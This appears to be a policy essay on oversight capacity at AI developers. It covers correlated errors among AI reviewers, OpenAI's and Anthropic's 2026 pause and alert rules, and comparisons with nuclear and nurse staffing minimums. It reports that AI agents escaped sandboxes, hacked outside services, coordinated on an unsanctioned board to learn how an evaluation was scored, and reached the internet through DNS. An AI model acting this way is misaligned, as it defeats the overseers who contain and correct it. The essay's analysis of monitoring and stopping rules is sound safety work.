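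In later tests on stronger models, newer models escaped unnoticed more often from AISI's weakest sandbox, while Anthropic's automated red team generally did better with a more capable model. These results suggest that better models can strengthen either the overseer or the system it oversees, so a company cannot assume that its AI overseers will keep up just because it upgrades them.

### Shared mistakes

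A company might try to make up for a weak AI reviewer by running many of them and taking a vote. This works well only if they make their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far ten AI judges shared their errors and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The standard formula for how many independent judges a correlated group is worth is

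effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation. Ten judges at 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones, which is the figure Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred would be worth 4.6, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8. Copies of a single model would presumably be much more alike. At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred copies are worth about 1.2 independent reviewers.

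Buying models from several companies protects against shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer, but also among models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with accuracy after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and harder questions explained little of it. Hossain and colleagues found that dependence was stronger among accurate frontier judges, even those from different providers. The most accurate models, which a company would most want as reviewers, may therefore be the least able to correct one another.

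A different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" at grading work against set criteria. The two types made correlated errors, and passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreements among the human graders or unwritten conventions, but the paper could not separate the causes.

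These studies mostly concern ordinary questions and grading, so the correlations they found may not hold for sabotage or deception. But correlated errors could still have a large effect on oversight. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 out of 100 dangerous cases, and every copy of it would miss 8 of those because of a shared blind spot. A hundred copies would still miss those 8. Adding one person who catches only half of them would reduce the number missed to 4. A fairly mediocre human reviewer could therefore add more than the other 99 copies, provided that the human's blind spots are different.

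A hundred copies of an AI overseer can read a hundred times as many transcripts as one, if each copy reads different ones. A capacity condition should therefore credit copies for how much they can read, but give them almost no credit as second opinions on the same material.

Shared blind spots are more serious when the reviewer comes from the same family as the model it reviews. If training gave both models the same unwanted aim, or the same tendency to overlook some kind of misconduct, their agreement would be very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

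### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic tried an AI reviewer on its own risk analysis in August 2026. According to The Next Web, it gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft Risk Report misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It began by disclosing the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful.

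It also made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment, although it could have published a more abstract description. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It acknowledged that the first two deserved more detail, given more time, but released the report anyway.

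This is reasonable evidence that an AI reviewer can add something. The reviewer searched records that outsiders rarely see, found faults that the company accepted, and finished before the report was published. METR published its review of the report's section on automated research almost twelve weeks after the report came out.

But nobody outside the company can tell what Claude missed. METR's staff found that the public version understated how much Anthropic's research had accelerated. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that METR used the private report's figures to calculate a pace 1.97 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Claude's three criticisms were about other matters. The two reviews may have covered different sections, so comparing them is not a fair test of either. Anthropic could test both fairly by giving Claude and human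 reviewers the same draft with several deliberate omissions.

A review's effect on the company also matters. After reviewing the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Claude's review led to criticisms being published alongside a report that Anthropic had decided not to delay. An AI reviewer adds less oversight capacity if the company can agree with its findings without changing its plans.

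Claude would not meet Anthropic's standard for outside reviewers. The company's scaling policy requires that reviewers have no financial interest in it and that their success does not depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. Anthropic also wants them to know how evaluations can mislead. A model might have that knowledge, but it is not independent of Anthropic if the company trains it, runs it and can replace it.

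In the same policy, Anthropic warns that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, models may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may also be good at deception and at obscuring evidence. It recommends that the whole industry then hold analyses of threats from AI to very high standards and consider that models may have manipulated much of the key evidence, but it says it cannot commit to doing this alone. For itself, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for threats, including misconduct by AI systems. If the same kind of model produces the evidence and searches it, the company needs some check that does not depend on that model.

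### Keeping up with the work

The case for relying on AI overseers is that only AI systems can expand as fast as the work that AI systems do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If each line needed the same human attention as before, a team of 50 reviewers would have to grow to 400. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development by September 2026.

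Anthropic's check of its contractor platforms shows that AI can screen more text than any human team could read. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything people had typed in the 133 million exchanges with the biological filters off. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But reading flagged transcripts can only expose false alarms. To estimate what Sonnet 5 missed, staff would also have had to plant harmful conversations or read some that it had not flagged.

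Those who want a human minimum can reply that software examines only what someone has told it to examine. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that one of the break-ins during the company's hacking tests happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic had capable models throughout those three months but had not decided to search the test transcripts.

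People also need to understand the work well enough to notice when the AI reviewers are wrong. Zinner quotes a warning in Anthropic's November securities filing that the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude accelerates its research, to a point where no group of humans could easily understand and control them. A company that let its human reviewers go because the software was doing well would have trouble noticing a later decline.

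Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was considering human approval for some research decisions. The benefit would depend on how many decisions the requirement covered and what the approvers could check. If each decision took four hours to review, two people working full time could handle 20 a week. At 2,000 a week, the company would need 200 people, or approvals would become cursory. Approval would also be a weak check if the approver saw only a summary written by the model that proposed the experiment. An approval rule would become part of a capacity condition if it required a minimum review time and access to the underlying evidence for each decision, and the company did not proceed without both.

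The volume of AI activity is a convincing reason to count AI systems as overseers for routine reading, because human reviewers alone would leave most of the record unread. It is a much weaker reason to count them for choosing what to search, testing the AI reviewers and approving the few decisions with the largest consequences. A human minimum makes sense for those tasks, and it should be based on how much work they involve rather than on the total amount of AI activity.

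### What an AI reviewer would have to show

The most direct evidence would come from planted faults. The developer would have people look for them with and without the AI reviewer, and measure the reviewer's contribution by the difference in the share of faults missed. Suppose the people alone miss 20% of the faults and the AI reviewer alone misses 10%. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 2%. If they actually miss 8%, the AI reviewer has reduced misses by 12 percentage points, and the developer should not claim the 18 points it would get by assuming independence.

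The test of an AI reviewer needs enough faults to support the claim about its miss rate. If the reviewer finds all of 59 independent, representative faults, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such faults. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to find all of 299. If each of 300 faults took a person four hours to devise and check, the work would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks for one full-time employee. Counting AI reviewers toward oversight capacity would therefore require human staff to test them.

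Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes, and choosing the voting method before applying it to new data. For oversight, some examples should come from a model that is trying to fool the reviewer, because a reviewer that catches ordinary mistakes may fail against deliberate concealment. Testing would need to be repeated for each new reviewer, as it would for each new model.

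Outsiders could run such tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how well people and systems oversee AI agents. The company also plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators would have to keep the list of planted faults off the company's systems, because a reviewer with the access Claude had in August could look up the answers.

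## Decision procedures and the power to stop

A reviewer who spots a problem can do little if nobody has to act on the warning. In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching Challenger in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Mowshowitz uses the launch in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* as an example of advice failing because the advisers had no veto, and suggests giving each safety group an emergency stop.

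In the formula for stopping harmful behaviour, A is the chance that someone acts in time. If A is 10%, a company with perfect logs, monitors and reviewers still stops only one harmful act in ten.

### What a decision procedure has to settle

A company has to decide who receives the evidence, who may dissent, who may veto, what happens if nobody answers, and how fast it can halt a run.

The people in charge of a training run usually know the most about it, but they also lose the most time if it stops. The evidence should therefore also go to someone with no stake in the schedule. For dissent to work, staff must be able to object without risking their jobs, and someone must be required to reply.

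A veto matters most when reviewers disagree. Suppose three senior people review a dangerous training run, and each has a 50% chance of recognising the danger. If one of them decides alone, the company has a 50% chance of stopping the run, and a majority vote does no better. If any of the three can veto the run and their judgements are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. However, this also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer would wrongly object to 10% of safe runs, the three would block 27% of them. The benefit also shrinks if all three rely on the same document, because an omission could mislead them all.

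Giving a reviewer the power to block a launch can also change who gets the job. A company might prefer to appoint someone agreeable, and a reviewer who never objects is less useful than an independent adviser without a veto who has to persuade people.

If a training run continues by default when nobody answers an alert, an alert sent early on Sunday can go unread until Monday without anyone having chosen to take the risk. If the run pauses by default, someone has to take responsibility for restarting it. Automatic pauses waste some time on false alarms, but two unnecessary one-hour pauses a week would take up only 1.2% of a run's time.

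Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, so the group has no veto. A committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

### OpenAI's summer: the break-in and the August rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated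 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of frontier models and large reinforcement learning runs. Because it chose what to monitor by estimating the danger, its mistaken estimate left it without a correct warning beforehand or a monitor to catch the escape.

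OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured and red-teamed its research systems and extended its monitoring.

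On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. The company required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and much of that work stayed paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research moved first. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models were aligned.

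The August changes included a rule for unresolved alerts. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity".

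eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as an immediate halt, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording. Under the August rule, people still had to stop the activity themselves. The rule did put the burden of proof in the right place, since uncertainty was a reason to pause. But even if everyone met the targets, an agent could continue for an hour after the system noticed it.

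OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors (running models, as opposed to adjusting their weights). If 10,000 chips are running models, the company needs about 2,000 more to monitor them. Monitoring then takes a sixth of the combined total, slightly less than the "fifth of an advanced computing cluster" in eWeek's account. An overhead this large gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to monitor less unless a rule prevents it.

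### The September failure and the return to training

The new arrangements failed on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the access to a configuration error. The monitor detected the access within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff had to end the run by hand.

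If this was a highest-priority alert, the August rule gave the teams about 45 minutes from the start of the behaviour to either rule out a false alarm or pause the agent. The run continued for about two hours after that, long enough for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take more than 700 actions. This happened even though OpenAI had the evidence, had people looking at it, and had written a rule for this situation a month earlier.

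A later review found that the monitor had also missed other attempts to reach the internet by the same method. A faster stop would have ended the run that the reviewer was examining, but it could not have halted attempts that nobody knew about.

OpenAI then paused all use of its most capable models with tools, including training and evaluation. It also planned to restart training from scratch to remove the model's tendency to misbehave. The pause was much broader than the August rule required, since that rule covered only the activity behind an alert. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that the models would remain stopped "until we have hardened our systems further". An outsider could not check whether this condition had been met, because it did not specify how much hardening was enough.

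KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 23 October, about a month after the incident, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after tightening its security and barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments with several layers of isolation. The company tested these environments by having its strongest models attack them. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

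Finding such weaknesses before resuming is better than finding them in a live run, and it suggests that the red team was trying, but it does not show how many remained. Most of the published changes concern containment, which limits what a model can do even if nobody is watching. They are good safeguards, but they do not show that OpenAI's reviewers would respond faster next time.

In November, OpenAI addressed the speed of stopping more directly in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that post, describes a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

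The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If the monitoring system takes 30 minutes to issue an alert and the teams take another 30 minutes to decide, those 35 seconds are about 1% of the total time. The automatic stop could make a larger difference because it removes the human decision. In September, a working automatic stop would have ended the run soon after the first alert. OpenAI already had an automatic stop then, so the useful evidence would be how often the new one works in unannounced drills.

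### The September guidelines

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to train at all. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

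According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the documentation should cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Among other things, the company should keep tamper-proof records of agents' interactions, and its monitors should catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour. The second requirement is a performance measure, but 卜 gives no figure for it. Staff should have a plan ready to pause all affected training immediately if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole.

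卜 also reports that in September OpenAI was putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them. This does not show that every run already followed them, so the table lists them separately from the rules and mechanisms that OpenAI has described as operating.

| Practice at OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required by August |
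| Pause if teams cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Expected of staff by August |
| Stop within 35 seconds of an order, and automatic stop if a model reaches the internet | In place by November |
| Safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run | Recommended in September, introduction under way |
| Written dissent from another team | Recommended in September, introduction under way |
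| Veto for each senior reviewer | Recommended in September, introduction under way |
| Automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | Recommended in September, introduction under way |
| Responsibility for safety in performance reviews | Recommended in September, introduction under way |
| Access for auditors to check the safety case | Recommended in September, introduction under way |
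| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | Long-term aim |

To write the dissent, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The team that wants to train the model has to respond. Because the dissenter is assigned to disagree, dissent depends less on personal courage. The dissenter still needs enough time and access to find problems. A two-page objection written after an afternoon's reading would technically satisfy the rule without adding much oversight.

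The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The head of safety can now block a run that everyone else wants, which was not possible under a procedure in which leaders could reject the safety group's advice. But the other two named leaders are responsible for research, so they have strong reasons to want the run to go ahead. The guidelines would be stronger if the company also published how often leaders used the veto and whether those who did kept their posts.

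The automatic pause on unanswered alerts takes effect if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, as might happen at night. It would probably not have stopped the run on 20 September, because a reviewer responded within three minutes. The relevant rule was the August one on unresolved alerts, which relied on people to act. A company needs both rules, and it could make the August rule automatic too, so that a run pauses after 30 minutes unless a named person certifies that the alert is false.

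凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) says that senior leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives the people with the most influence over the schedule a personal reason to care about safety, but it could also make them reluctant to call something an incident. The incentive would work better if the reviews rewarded reporting problems early and pausing in response to an alert, even if the alert turned out to be false.

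Under the same guidelines, developers should trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or score other models. This makes a stop more complete, because ending a run does not remove the model's influence if another model has already learned from its output.

Auditors should get enough access to verify the safety case, and internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to review it. This could reveal when a well-written case rests on weak tests. Auditors would still have no power to stop the training run, so their findings would matter only if someone with a veto received them before it began.

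### Whether staff can dissent

The guidelines formally provide for dissent, but whether staff dissent also depends on how safe they feel. In October, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly, but that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do the same.

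All three had worked on oversight. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's safety case programme, and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the same investigation. OpenAI lost a leader of its safety case programme around the time it introduced its new guidelines.

The letter gives only one side, and outsiders cannot settle who is right about the dismissals. News reports mentioned alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The three deny leaking to the press and believe their contacts with outside groups were within the scope of their jobs. They write that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Wang also describes opening an executive's email by accident, through access the IT department had failed to remove, and reporting it within minutes.

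The complaint about unclear rules is easier to assess, because it does not depend on whether the dismissals were fair. A company has legitimate secrets, so its staff need to know what they may share with an auditor. If they have to guess, careful people will share less, and the auditor will learn less. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without reopening the dismissal cases.

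They also asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. They feared that the company might use the dismissals as a reason to limit its work with METR. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring later in October, so outside work continued at least until then, though the testing itself may have been done earlier.

### Anthropic's approval chain

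Anthropic's procedure concentrates authority in two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy in force since 8 July 2026 does not explain what happens if they disagree about a Risk Report or the plans that follow from it.

The Responsible Scaling Officer must make sure that the policy gets "sufficient resources", which directly affects oversight capacity. The officer also approves decisions about models, and so should know if evaluators are overstretched when a decision comes up. But Anthropic sets no level of resources below which the officer must refuse approval. The officer is also a member of staff and may find it hard to block the chief executive.

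The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report when Anthropic argues, for example, that a new model's help with hacking adds little because rivals already offer the same help. If the company instead argues that its own tests and monitoring keep the risk low, the two officials can approve the report alone, even though this argument depends more on the quality of Anthropic's oversight. A capacity condition could require wider approval whenever a decision relies on tests or monitors whose performance is uncertain.

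The reports also do not always come before a step up in capability. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months rather than with every model. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Later reports discuss how the company made such decisions and whether they still look reasonable, which helps it learn from them, but by then the model may have been in use for weeks.

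Anthropic has more developed channels for staff to object. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Report. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, at least one available recipient sits on the board. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and the company promises to protect those who make them from retaliation. It also invites internal criticism of every draft Risk Report but, unlike OpenAI's guidelines, does not assign someone to argue the opposite case.

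The trust can request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That check would catch a missing approval, but it does not cover whether an approved decision was good. The policy also sets no deadline for answering an alert or stopping a run, although Anthropic may have internal rules for both.

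### Anthropic's pause on general release

When OpenAI announced its August changes, Anthropic saw no need to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Its confidence was already open to question, because its models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

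Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November, twenty days after the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

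OpenAI paused training and internal work, but released Astra to the public sixteen days after announcing that its largest training run was on hold. Anthropic instead paused general release, which keeps new models away from most potential misusers and gives evaluators more time to test them. Pausing release alone does little to prevent theft of the weights, or harm caused by a model while Anthropic's staff are using it. If research is speeding up because models do more of the work inside the company, those internal risks may grow fastest.

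Anthropic's July policy did not clearly require the pause. Its firmer commitments apply only when Anthropic has a significant lead or can be confident that other relevant developers are following its recommendations for the industry. In other cases, the company says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". That wording allows a pause at any time, but staff and the public cannot tell from it when to expect one. It also leaves the end of the pause to the company's judgement, unless Anthropic states what its safety teams must demonstrate first.

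### Whether the conditions came before the failures

Companies already had general rules for stopping. METR found that their policies provided for halting development and deployment if mitigations were not enough to manage the risks. But the companies mostly lacked a specific condition for stopping that applied before something went wrong.

The restrictions on Astra come closest to a condition written in advance. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and the company imposed the restrictions when it thought Astra might have reached that level. But it defined many of the detailed security requirements only in the weeks after the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework.

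The two-week pause followed the July failure. In September, OpenAI had a rule for stopping the individual run but failed to apply it in time. It then chose a much wider pause, which no published rule had specified, and worked out the technical requirements for resuming during the pause. Anthropic presented its November pause as a way to let safety catch up, not as a response to a particular accident. That pause is good evidence that a developer can act early, but it came from a leadership decision rather than a rule triggered by a measured shortfall.

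These cases weaken the objection that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. OpenAI stopped twice within three months despite what it described as "great cost and delays to frontier research". But its pauses lasted weeks. A company might need nine months to build a missing evaluation team, and competitors could do far more in that time, so a willingness to stop briefly is weaker evidence that a developer would accept a strict capacity condition.

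The public also sees only the pauses that companies announce, not the occasions when oversight was too weak and work continued without an accident. OpenAI's unmonitored July tests were one such occasion until the break-in. A few well-publicised pauses therefore show that companies can stop, but give little evidence of how reliably they do so when oversight falls behind.

Detailed rules can reasonably follow failures, since few people would have thought to write one about an agent using DNS to reach a chatbot. A capacity condition does not require such foresight. Before July, OpenAI could have required a working monitor on every run in which a model used tools, whatever it thought the model could do. Before September, it could have required the automatic stop to pass a drill on each system where it was supposed to work. The monitor might not have prevented the break-in, but it would have given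 someone a chance to notice it. A drill could have exposed the broken stop before it was needed.

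## Minimum staffing rules in other industries

The American rule on minimum staffing at nuclear reactors also followed a failure, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. At the time, a plant needed only one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. Since 1984, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required a minimum crew on every shift. This is a capacity condition because a company may run the reactor only while enough qualified people are there to watch it.

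### Reactor crews in the United States

The NRC licenses operators, who may work a reactor's controls, and senior operators, who may also direct other operators. The minimum crew depends on how many reactors a plant has, how many are running and how many control rooms they use. These are some of the combinations in the rule:

| Plant | Reactors running | Senior operators per shift | Operators per shift |
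|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | None | 1 | 1 |
| One reactor | One | 2 | 2 |
| Two reactors, one control room | Two | 2 | 3 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | Two | 3 | 4 |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | Three | 4 | 6 |

A nuclear plant with one reactor needs more than one senior operator on shift to run it, except for temporary deviations that its technical specifications allow. If only one is on shift, the plant may keep the reactor shut down. A reactor counts as running unless it is in cold shutdown or refuelling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets this requirement in its *Conditions of licenses*, which apply to every operating licence for a power reactor. The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence for cause.

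The minimum crew size at a nuclear plant depends on the work the crew has to do. While a reactor is running, a senior operator must always be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. In a 1980 interim rule, the NRC explained that this takes two senior operators, so that one can stay in the control room while the shift supervisor moves around the site. Two reactors that share a control room need five licensed people, while two with separate control rooms need seven. According to the NRC's *Shift Staffing*, the regulator planned to base the minimum crew on job and task analyses, estimates of accident risk, and a survey of practice at American and foreign plants.

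To meet a minimum for each shift, a company needs a much larger staff overall. The NRC's review criteria for large reactors call for enough licensed people to fill five rotating crews, or 20 people for a plant with one running reactor. To keep operators in practice, the licensing rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require each one to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning, so a company cannot fill its crews with licence holders who moved to desk jobs years ago.

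The rule has lasted four decades, which is good evidence that a regulator can impose a capacity condition on a whole industry. But that record doesn't show how many accidents the rule has prevented, because existing plants all came under it at about the same time and there is no comparison group.

The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) explains that these numbers fit large light-water reactors, the standard American type, but could be too high or too low for other designs. A company can propose its own minimum under newer rules, which appear in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, as *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*. If a plant's safety depends on what its operators do, the company must support its numbers with studies of how people would perform the work. The NRC must approve the staffing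 plan as part of the operating licence.

The plan must also explain how the crew can get help from an engineer in situations their procedures and training do not cover. NRC staff check how quickly the engineer would respond. They have already accepted a plan from NuScale, which designs small reactors, that does not include a dedicated technical adviser on each shift. They relied partly on a staffing test in a control room, an analysis of the operators' tasks, and evidence that the crew would have ample time to call for help.

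### Britain's nuclear baseline

British nuclear regulation covers many more people than the control room crew but sets no minimum staffing number. Licence Condition 36, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to nuclear site licences, requires the licence holder to maintain "adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation and to control any change to its organisation that may affect safety. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, gives the full text of the condition.

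The company shows that it has enough people by drawing up a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts that matter for safety and the staff and skills they require. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) calls this the "people safety case". The baseline includes managers, board members, maintenance workers, people who write safety cases, independent reviewers and headquarters staff. The same person should not both run an activity and oversee it.

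The company then compares the staff it needs with the staff it has. It must allow for leave, training and sickness through a "utilisation factor", the share of time a person is available. If the work requires ten people full time and each person is available 80% of the time, the company needs 12.5 people. ONR also warns inspectors that "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient", because the people in them must have the skill and time to do the work. An established company can point to a good safety record at its present staffing level, but it cannot assume that level is right.

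If there is a gap, the company needs a plan to fill it and a way to stay safe in the meantime, which may mean delaying work. The company can continue if it can justify doing so. The British rule is therefore softer than the American one, under which a missing senior operator can keep a reactor shut down.

The British rule is stronger on staffing cuts. The company must classify each proposed change by its importance for safety and justify it in writing. ONR can order the company to halt a reorganisation, and the company may not resume it without ONR's consent. Inspectors also look for "salami slicing", in which a company makes a large change through a series of small ones. For example, a safety department of 20 that loses two people a year will halve in five years.

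Building such a system takes time. After three years of discussions with the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station, ONR assessed the company's arrangements and found that they had the essential elements. As with the American rule, this shows that a company can meet the requirement, but not how much safer that makes it.

### Nurses and patients

Hospitals provide better evidence on outcomes because they treat many patients and record deaths. California has enforced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios since 2004, and the Australian state of Queensland introduced them in selected public hospitals in 2016. Hartmann Science Center's *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, a short summary of the main Queensland study, gives Queensland's minimums as one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night.

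Queensland is an especially useful test because researchers measured hospitals before the rule and two years after it. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals subject to the rule with 28 that treated similar patients but were exempt. The researchers used records of about 232,000 patients from 2016 and 257,000 from 2018, and surveyed 17,010 nurses about staffing.

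In the hospitals with ratios, the odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. In the exempt hospitals they rose by 7%, which could have been chance. Dividing one change by the other gives

0.89 / 1.07 ≈ 0.83

so the odds of death fell by about 17% relative to the exempt hospitals. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts this relative fall between 7% and 26%. Readmissions within a week rose by 6% in the exempt hospitals and did not change in the others. Patients' stays became shorter everywhere, but more so in hospitals with ratios.

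The state chose which hospitals to cover, so they may have differed from the exempt ones in ways that affected the results. The study took only one measurement before the rule, so it also cannot show whether the covered hospitals were already improving faster. Some caution is also warranted because Queensland's health department commissioned the research and helped pay for it, according to the department's *Nurse-to-patient ratios*.

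McHugh and colleagues also checked whether staffing explained the improvement. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. At that rate, a relative fall of 17% would require about two and a half fewer patients per nurse. That would be a large change in two years, so part of the fall may have had other causes, although the 7% estimate is uncertain. The rule did affect staffing. Among 36 hospitals with reliable figures, the number with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell from 30 to 21, and most of the change was in hospitals that had to comply.

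*Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* compared 31 English hospital trusts at a single point in time, which is a weaker form of evidence. Among medical patients, mortality was 20% lower in trusts with six or fewer patients per nurse than in those with ten or more, but 11% lower after adjustment for other differences between the trusts. Among surgical patients, the adjusted gap could have been due to chance. The number of patients per healthcare support worker, a less qualified role, made no difference to medical patients' mortality after adjustment. A rule that counted all ward staff alike could therefore have encouraged hospitals to hire people who would not have reduced deaths.

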